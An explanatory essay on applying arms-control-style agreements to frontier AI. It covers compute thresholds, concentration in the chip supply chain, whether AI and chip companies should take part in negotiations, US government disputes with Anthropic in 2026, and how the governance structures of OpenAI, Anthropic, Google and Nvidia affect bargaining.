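# Bringing AI and chip companies into arms-control-style agreements

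## Arms control, frontier AI and the companies behind it

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build or use. In recent years, researchers have proposed similar agreements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed eight of these proposals and observed that such agreements rely largely on controlling the hardware that frontier AI needs. Private companies design, manufacture and operate that hardware, and they also train the models. An agreement between two governments on frontier AI would therefore mostly restrict things that neither government makes.

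An "arms-control-style agreement" is any mutual commitment to limit, disclose or refrain from developing or using a dangerous technology, whether or not it is a treaty.

### What an arms control agreement does

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use "arms control" to mean any agreement by which states control a weapon at some stage from research to use in war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions ban the weapons but not the underlying technology. Other agreements restrict only how armies may use a weapon.

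New START, a nuclear treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had the usual elements of an arms control agreement. It let both countries keep their long-range nuclear weapons but limited how many each could deploy. Each side regularly declared its forces to the other, and inspectors visited bases to check the declarations. If one side breached the treaty, the other's main recourse was to stop complying too. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States stopped sharing its own data.

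Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds, and that states comply mostly because they fear retaliation in kind. States broke a binding ban on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success. Before ratifying the 1925 protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another country broke it.

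A threat to respond in kind works only if each side can find out what the other is doing. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. It can involve inspectors, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or rely only on each country's own intelligence services, as under the early US-Soviet missile treaties. It also carries a risk, because the openness that reassures a rival may show it where to strike. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an AI agreement into rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms such as chip tracking and inspections.

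AI fits this pattern awkwardly. Only armies buy nuclear warheads, but the same AI chip can serve a weapons laboratory, a bank or a search engine. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and expect attempts to "bottle up" the technology to fail because too many actors would have to agree. They also stress that a state must be *able* to comply. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, and the restraint both sides had shown towards cities collapsed. Governments presumably have even less control over companies with shareholders and foreign customers than over their own air forces, which is one reason to ask whether those companies should take part in negotiations.

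Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more hopeful. He argues that training a frontier model takes such large and expensive infrastructure that governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. He disagrees with Lamberth and Scharre less than it appears, because they write about military uses of AI in general and he writes only about the largest training runs. His case rests on the stated assumption that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would enable more actors to break an agreement.

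### Compute and FLOP

Compute is the computing work used in training or running a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and its successor GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre can do it. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single H100 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years, at that rate. A hundred thousand H100s would need 12 days at their peak rate, but closer to a month in practice.

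An agreement can limit either the total compute used in a training run, which the developer knows, or the maximum computing speed of the machines in a data centre, which the operator knows. The choice therefore affects which company has to supply the information.

Belfield explains that regulators would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but often nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained. They turned to compute because a developer can state the planned amount beforehand. When he wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP was the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, though it is a rough proxy for danger.

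Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses the "H100-equivalent" to compare whole fleets of chips. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

### From chip to model

A frontier model depends on a long chain of companies. A chip firm designs an AI chip and usually pays another firm to manufacture it, on machines built by a third. A cloud company installs the chips in a data centre. An AI developer, which often rents the chips, uses them to train a model and then decides who gets access to it. The table draws on estimates of market concentration along the chain as of July 2026 from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and on estimates from Epoch AI's hardware data, including *Introducing the AI Chip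 Users explorer* (2026).

| Stage | Leading firms | Share or count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia: over 60% of AI computing capacity | Epoch AI |
| Chip manufacture: memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Three firms hold the whole market for high-bandwidth memory | Akimitsu |
| Chip manufacture: advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | Akimitsu |
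| Manufacturing machines | ASML | 100% of extreme-ultraviolet machines | Akimitsu |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Model training | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Together about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Release | About a dozen providers | Largest: 19% of usage on one platform | Akimitsu |

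Estimates of Nvidia's position vary. Akimitsu cites analysts who credit one firm with about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which models run. That is well above Epoch AI's figure, probably because large cloud companies now design chips for their own services. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei among them. These chips add to the world's computing capacity but may barely appear in sales figures, so a rule covering only chip sales would miss many of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that AMD also sells AI chips and that Broadcom helps large data-centre operators design theirs.

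Most of these designers own no factories and depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes many non-AI chips, and TSMC is more dominant in AI chips, especially in advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabrication plants needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. China is building its own supply chain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that this chain already produces some notable AI chips but considers monitoring production feasible.

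Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, which makes them the narrowest point in the chip supply chain. Chip factories also need many other machines, and five firms hold 70% of the market for wafer-fabrication equipment as a whole, according to Akimitsu's figures.

*The Closing Window* (2026) rates tracking new chip production as considerably easier than tracking chips that firms have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate the difficulty of tracking sold chips with Epoch AI's data. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a named owner. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

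Most of the traceable chips belong to the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the largest data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both are reportedly interested in owning more. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own very large numbers of chips. Some companies also rent computing capacity to their competitors. Google rents it to Anthropic, and SpaceX, whose own AI developer is SpaceXAI, rents it to both Google and Anthropic.

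Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the five frontier developers in the table used about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspecting only them would miss the rest. The median estimates range from 0.6 million H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI to 1.7 million for OpenAI, with wide margins of error, and Epoch AI puts the world total at roughly 16 to 20 million.

All five belong to American companies, and they are far from the only developers. Akimitsu measures how crowded each stage is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which antitrust authorities use:

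HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each *s* is one participant's share of the market, as a fraction. Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same concentration. That number is one for extreme-ultraviolet machines and about 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory. For developers of frontier models in 2025, the index was around 490, equivalent to about 20 firms. This count defines "frontier" loosely, including 164 models released that year rather than only the very best. Grouped by country, Chinese organisations released 48% of the same models and American ones 41%, which gives an index of about 4,000, equivalent to two and a half countries. Two governments could therefore represent most of the industry, but each would represent many competing firms.

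The developer makes the last decision, which is whether and how to release a model. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, which allows it to restrict or withdraw access later. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but then anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot recall. Chinese models with published weights drew about 66% of activity on the platform OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu, who cautions that one platform does not capture all use. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that choices about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction, and that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules.

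### Four kinds of arrangement

Governments and companies can bind themselves, or each other, in four ways.

A treaty between states binds governments, and it affects companies only when each government writes its commitments into domestic law. A state that suspects cheating has to raise the matter with the other state because it has no authority over a foreign company. Less formal understandings between governments work in much the same way.

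A law or licence binds a company whether or not it agrees, and the government can fine it, take it to court or refuse it permission. Belfield sorts the requirements on AI developers into four groups: giving notice before a frontier training run, describing their security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. The main instrument for chip firms is the export licence, a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer.

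A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government that no law enforces as such. A developer might promise, for example, to let government testers examine a model before release. Such pledges can be made quickly because they don't need a legislature's approval. Breaking one damages the company's reputation somewhat and may prompt a law. Lamberth and Scharre's favourable view of informal deals does not automatically apply to company pledges, because their evidence concerns states that feared retaliation.

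An agreement between companies has no government as a party. Rival developers might promise one another to hold back a certain kind of model until it passes agreed tests. Each then has some assurance that it will not lose customers to the others by holding back, but competition law may forbid such coordination.

In Belfield's scheme, national laws, an international agency and a treaty would support one another. The laws would require developers to accept oversight, and the agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify that each country's laws met a common standard. Under the treaty, countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Within a country, a developer that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Because access to chips is the incentive for both countries and developers, the scheme relies on the few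 firms that make and sell them. Belfield acknowledges that building the scheme may take decades.

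## Why governments may need companies at the table, and why they may not

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued that international agreements on AI will fail unless technology companies help to write them. Ian Bremmer is a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy. At the time, Mustafa Suleyman led Inflection AI, an AI developer that had signed voluntary safety pledges in July 2023, so his own company might have been one of those helping to write the agreements.

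Bremmer and Suleyman argue that companies should take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI. They first point out that the compute used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, while the European Union had needed ten years or more to regulate internet platforms. They also write that, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and where. Because these companies guard their algorithms and computing power closely, they alone understand most of what they are creating. Governments negotiating among themselves would therefore be making promises about a technology they neither understand nor control.

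Bremmer and Suleyman attach conditions to including companies. Companies would not have the rights of states, governments would keep a final veto, and some matters would stay with governments alone. Governments would also have to guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulators to its own interests. Bremmer and Suleyman give little detail about what signing would oblige a company to do.

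Arguments for including companies often conflate three claims: that companies have the relevant knowledge, that they physically control the technology, and that they can block ratification. Each claim would justify a different role for companies. If they only have knowledge, a government can consult them without giving them a say in the outcome, but if they can block ratification, it has to bargain with them.

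### States that bind their own industries

The opposing view is that governments can simply order companies to comply. This is the approach of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Only states would be parties to the treaty, and each would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or let any entity in its jurisdiction do so. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government would submit the developer's code, data and planned compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve.

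Within 120 days, each state would also have to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into declared facilities open to inspection. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. The drafters suggest that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, could cap total production, and companies would have no vote on the council.

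The drafters cite two American laws as precedents. Congress passed an act in 1998 to make companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Both laws show that a state can turn a treaty into duties for private firms. They are weaker evidence that it can do so against an industry's wishes, because much of the chemical industry had come to support both treaties.

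MIRI's draft treaty would also require a lot from the companies it leaves out of the negotiations. To find existing chips, governments would use sales records from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and the firms that build servers. Data-centre operators would declare what their chips were being used for. The drafters want future chips to have tamper-resistant monitoring mechanisms, and propose that government and industry develop them together, which they expect to take two to five years. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

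### What the US government has tried

Two disputes with Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how far compulsion works under existing American law.

In February, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. The Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that it gives the government several powers, which vary widely in strength. The government routinely uses the Act to move its own orders to the front of a company's queue. It can also demand information, and the Biden administration used that power to make AI developers report on their training activities and safety tests, under an order that has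 since been rescinded. The Act further allows the president to force contracts on a company and to allocate materials, services and facilities. That language is very broad, but courts have rarely tested it.

Rozenshtein thought the wording slightly favoured the government if it only wanted Anthropic's existing model without the contractual restrictions. He was more doubtful that the government could make Anthropic retrain the model. A retrained model looks like a new product, and federal regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. The administration apparently dropped the threat within days. According to Lawfare, it chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and ban it across the government, which raised other serious legal problems.

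The Act is an awkward tool for arms control because Congress wrote it to get industry to produce more, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would mostly require companies to do less. Its power to demand information would be useful. Its allocation power might let a president limit how much compute goes into training, much as the government rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War. But this would be a new use of the power, and a company would probably sue. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026.

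Export controls proved faster. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic disagreed with the decision but complied that night by disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export control authorities of this kind. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

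The episode shows that a government can switch off a leading model within hours, at least when an American company runs it on servers the company controls. It also lends some support to Bremmer and Suleyman's point about knowledge. Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the security concern, and that the technique behind the concern revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

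### Knowledge, control and ratification

Developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have begun recruiting weapons specialists to assess whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and deep expertise in the subject, but it cannot compel either company to share the results. Sofi proposes a legal duty to disclose such tests to an outside expert body, which would give governments the information without including companies in negotiations.

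A duty to disclose has limits, since officials can only demand information they know to ask for. This matters most when governments are drafting the rules. MIRI's drafters call many of their numerical thresholds guesses, and they leave the exact definitions of an AI chip and an AI chip factory to later annexes. Many of the people best able to write those definitions presumably work for the companies.

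Companies do not have all the relevant knowledge either. Shaw and colleagues helped organise a meeting in California in April 2026 that brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and weapons laboratories. Their premise was that developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the knowledge needed. For example, a developer may find that its model can describe how to make a pathogen, but still need a weapons expert to judge whether the method would work. Governments have also learned a good deal since 2023. Anthropic reports that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

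The claim about physical control is weaker for AI developers than Bremmer and Suleyman suggest. Anthropic decides from day to day who can use its models, but the June directive showed that its home government can overrule it. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent most of their chips, so a government could stop a training run by giving orders to the cloud company rather than the developer.

Chip firms are harder to compel, partly because some are outside the United States. The US government has direct authority over Nvidia, but TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands, so any agreement would need those governments to act or some other leverage over the two companies. Taiwan's participation is especially difficult because China would object to its signing as a state. MIRI's drafters point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it admits international nuclear inspectors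 under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chip factories.

A government can also ban production more easily than it can compel a company to invent something. It can order a factory to close or a shipment to stop, but it cannot get a reliable monitoring mechanism onto a chip by order alone, because it needs the designer's engineers to develop one. An order requiring Nvidia to design a chip it has never made would probably face the same legal objection as an order requiring Anthropic to retrain its model.

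There is less evidence that companies can block ratification. They have no formal veto over a treaty, but in the United States they can lobby the Senate, where 34 of the 100 members can defeat one. They can lobby again when Congress considers the laws needed to carry out the treaty. A president can avoid the Senate vote by making a less formal agreement, though imposing a new duty on companies may still require legislation. Companies' influence depends on whether they want the same thing, and they are often divided, both among themselves and internally.

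### Legitimacy and capture

Some critics accept that companies have useful knowledge but still do not want them to help make the rules. One World Trust's *Beyond the Paradox*, which replies directly to Bremmer and Suleyman, endorses most of their principles but warns that including technology companies could give the companies undue influence. It also says governments must gain the ability to halt AI development. Sofi notes that the companies best placed to design workable rules also have the strongest reason to resist any rule that constrains them more than their rivals.

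Shaw and colleagues favour early cooperation with industry. But they think a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy, and would probably reproduce inequalities that have long weakened nuclear and biological governance.

Bremmer and Suleyman's main safeguard is the states' veto. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, use a theory that helps explain why this may not be enough. The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three kinds of power: deciding a question, settling which questions come up at all, and shaping what people want. A veto protects governments only when a decision is being made. If companies have supplied the definitions, the risk estimates and the first draft, they may have ruled out the stricter options before any government votes.

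One reply is that companies will influence an agreement even without a seat, because they can lobby each government privately. A formal role could at least come with conditions, such as requiring companies to publish everything they submit. Bremmer and Suleyman would also invite scientists, trade unions and civil society groups. Their presence would probably help only if they, and the governments of smaller countries, had enough expertise to challenge the companies' figures. One World Trust therefore wants to raise AI expertise in all countries.

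Srivastava and Bullock doubt that companies are replacing states. They expect governments and companies to depend on each other while struggling for control. The Anthropic disputes fit this fairly well. In February the US government threatened to force the company to supply its technology, and in June it restricted who could use that technology.

### The case against any AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States should not negotiate such an agreement with anyone. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the article's middle section and that they then edited it. That section contains most of their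 case against verification.

They argue mainly that China would cheat. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, they write, while China's leadership would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, because it is behind in models and chips. They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise for as long as they can.

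The objection about verification applies mainly to agreements on how people use AI. MIRI's draft limits training and counts chips, physical objects that inspectors can look for. Dodge and Hochberg reply in effect that computing time is also hard to inspect or cap, but their own policy also depends on knowing where chips go and who uses them. They admit that current controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks are as much a problem for export controls as for a treaty, and a treaty might at least let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

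Their worry about unequal enforcement is harder to answer. Fear of retaliation deters only violations that the other side can detect, and a Chinese company hiding a training run might have its government's help, while an American one would have to worry about prosecutors and whistleblowers. Giving companies a seat at the table would not fix this, because a Chinese company would probably repeat its government's position. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves describe Chinese technology companies as part of the fabric of the state.

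MIRI's drafters concede that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their treaty, but they accept this because they regard the race itself as the greater danger. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years, so their policy would delay the problem without solving it. It would also need chip and cloud companies to cooperate, or at least to be closely supervised.

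### What a seat can mean in law

Companies cannot ordinarily be parties to a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. International organisations can also make treaties. After Iran nationalised its oil industry, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Iran's 1933 agreement with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company was both a contract and a treaty between the two governments. The court ruled in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

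Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal that companies sign agreements must therefore mean something else. A company can sign an enforceable contract with an international body, as firms exploring the deep seabed do with the International Seabed Authority. It can also sign a political declaration alongside governments, though no court will enforce it. Two United Nations agencies go further and let businesses take part in their regular work.

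The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives employers a vote. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. Delegates vote individually, and a new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers have a quarter of the delegates, so they cannot block a convention alone but can with enough government support. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it.

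At the International Labour Organization (ILO), the employers' delegate speaks for a national federation of businesses rather than a single company. This would be hard to copy for frontier AI, where one delegate might represent a handful of competing developers. The ILO also has workers' delegates to balance the employers, while no equally organised group exists to balance AI companies.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) admits individual companies as sector members, which pay to join one or more of its three sectors. These deal with radio, technical standards and development. The companies' engineers sit on the study groups that draft technical standards, and can chair them. Companies also help approve many purely technical standards, while member states decide on those with regulatory or policy implications. Only states vote at the conferences that revise the ITU's treaties,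 including the treaty that governs the use of radio frequencies.

An agreement on AI could divide the work in a similar way. Governments would decide what to limit and how strictly, and companies would help write the technical annexes on how to measure compute or identify an AI chip, for example. The risk of capture would remain, because a small change in a definition can exempt many chips.

### Which claims survive

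The strongest argument for including AI developers is their knowledge. It justifies consulting them early, requiring them to disclose what they find, and perhaps giving them a role like that of the ITU's sector members, but it does not justify a vote or a veto. Developers' physical control of their models gives them little claim to either while those models stay on servers their government can reach. Once weights are published, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, so both have a reason to talk before a release.

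The claim about physical control is partly true of chip firms. Governments can stop production or sales without the firms' consent, but they need the firms' engineers to build monitoring into new chips and to explain how production works. They also need the cooperation of the governments where the firms operate. Including the Netherlands and reaching some arrangement with Taiwan would probably help an agreement more than having ASML and TSMC sign it.

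Neither AI companies nor chip companies have shown that they can block ratification alone. They may still be able to make an agreement too damaging for a government to accept, especially if they act together.

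## How companies decide and how that changes the bargaining

A government that wants a company to accept limits on AI has to find out who can commit the company to them and who can reverse that commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, the board of directors has authority over a company's business. The board usually lets the chief executive negotiate and sign agreements, and it can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the board but rarely vote on business decisions. The directors would therefore ordinarily decide whether the company promises to train smaller models or sell fewer chips.

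A signed contract still binds a company after its chief executive leaves, but a promise made in a published policy lasts only until the company changes the policy.

### Blocking a decision without a vote

People with no formal say in a decision can still make it unworkable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave, and the board reversed its decision (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him.

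Staff can push a company towards caution or away from it. OpenAI's employees were defending a chief executive whom the directors distrusted, and many of those employees had been about to sell shares at a high price. In 2018, by contrast, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

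Suppliers matter too, because AI developers sign long contracts for compute. By early November 2026, Anthropic had purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though revenue had grown roughly twelvefold in a year. Anthropic would presumably still owe much of this money if an agreement stopped it from using the chips. A limit on training alone would hurt Anthropic less, because it could use the spare chips to serve customers.

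Some suppliers are also lenders and shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares in November. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of the stock and Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Google was still offering another $10 billion in financing, subject to conditions. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments. Google also sells competing models, so if Anthropic agreed to slow down, Google would lose as a supplier and shareholder but might gain as a competitor.

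Chip firms depend on a few large customers. In one quarter of 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's revenue. Such customers have no say in how Nvidia is run, but they can move their orders to a rival or design their own chips.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's share offering, considers who or what could delay the company's next training run. It rules out the company's own safety policy, its customers, its compute suppliers, its public shareholders and a researcher who resigns in protest, which leaves only the trust that appoints most of the board. That is probably right about a single researcher, but the events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that a threat to resign by almost the whole staff can have more effect.

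### Four legal structures

| Company | Who chooses the directors | What ordinary shareholders can block | Who else can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Very little | A foundation committee, which can halt a model's release |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses most, the founders the rest | Almost nothing while the founders agree | The trust, by replacing its directors |
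| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold most of the votes | Nothing that both founders support | No outside body |
| Nvidia | Shareholders, with one vote per share | A majority can replace the board | Large customers, by buying elsewhere |

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. At the time, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, regardless of the size of its stake.

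The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have opposed the conversion, obtained further terms. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and a foundation committee can stop a model's release. Of the four companies, OpenAI therefore has the clearest internal safety veto. But the veto covers releases, so a promise to buy less compute would probably go to the full board. At the time of the conversion, the boards of the foundation and the company also had almost the same members, which weakens the check.

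According to Fortune, only three companies have ever given the people charged with protecting their mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement failed at Ben & Jerry's and broke down at OpenAI in 2023. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied these arrangements, argues that OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended version of its share-offering document, describes how voting power is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the design, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain this power over time. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single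 share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Other employees hold shares that vote only on limited matters, and business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A serious split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to public shareholders. The share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the founders' company.

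The trust has strong formal powers, but it acts only through the directors it chooses. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust's influence also depends on when it appoints directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats on a seven-member board. The other three directors could therefore match its votes, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

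Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They seem a reasonable group to judge whether a company is keeping its promises, but they might need help judging whether a training run is dangerous.

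Google DeepMind, which develops Google's AI, is a division of Alphabet and has no separate shareholders. It spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google refused in 2021. A promise by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, therefore needs Alphabet's support. Google's founders, Page and Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes because their shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can propose resolutions on AI, but they cannot pass one that both founders oppose.

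Nvidia has no controlling shareholder. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, owns less than 4%, and large investment funds own much of the rest. In principle, these investors could replace a board that agreed to sell fewer chips. They have had little reason to, because the company has grown quickly and its management has lobbied against tighter export controls.

A law would make limits easier for any of these boards to accept. Shareholders could hardly sue directors for obeying it, but they may complain about a voluntary sacrifice, even though courts usually defer to directors' judgement. Directors of a public benefit corporation can defend a costly decision by pointing to the company's public purpose, but they are not forced to make one, and members of the public cannot sue to enforce that purpose. Fan and Nguyen would amend corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on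 the board. Such a committee would give governments an obvious group to deal with, although a rule for start-ups would not cover Alphabet or Nvidia.

### Internal politics in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

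No outsider could have stopped this change, because the earlier policy let the board approve amendments after consulting the trust and gave customers, governments and the public no part in the process. The episode shows the risk of relying on company policies in an arms-control-style agreement. But it also suggests that Anthropic might agree to pause if its rivals do, even if it won't pause alone. In September, Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety.

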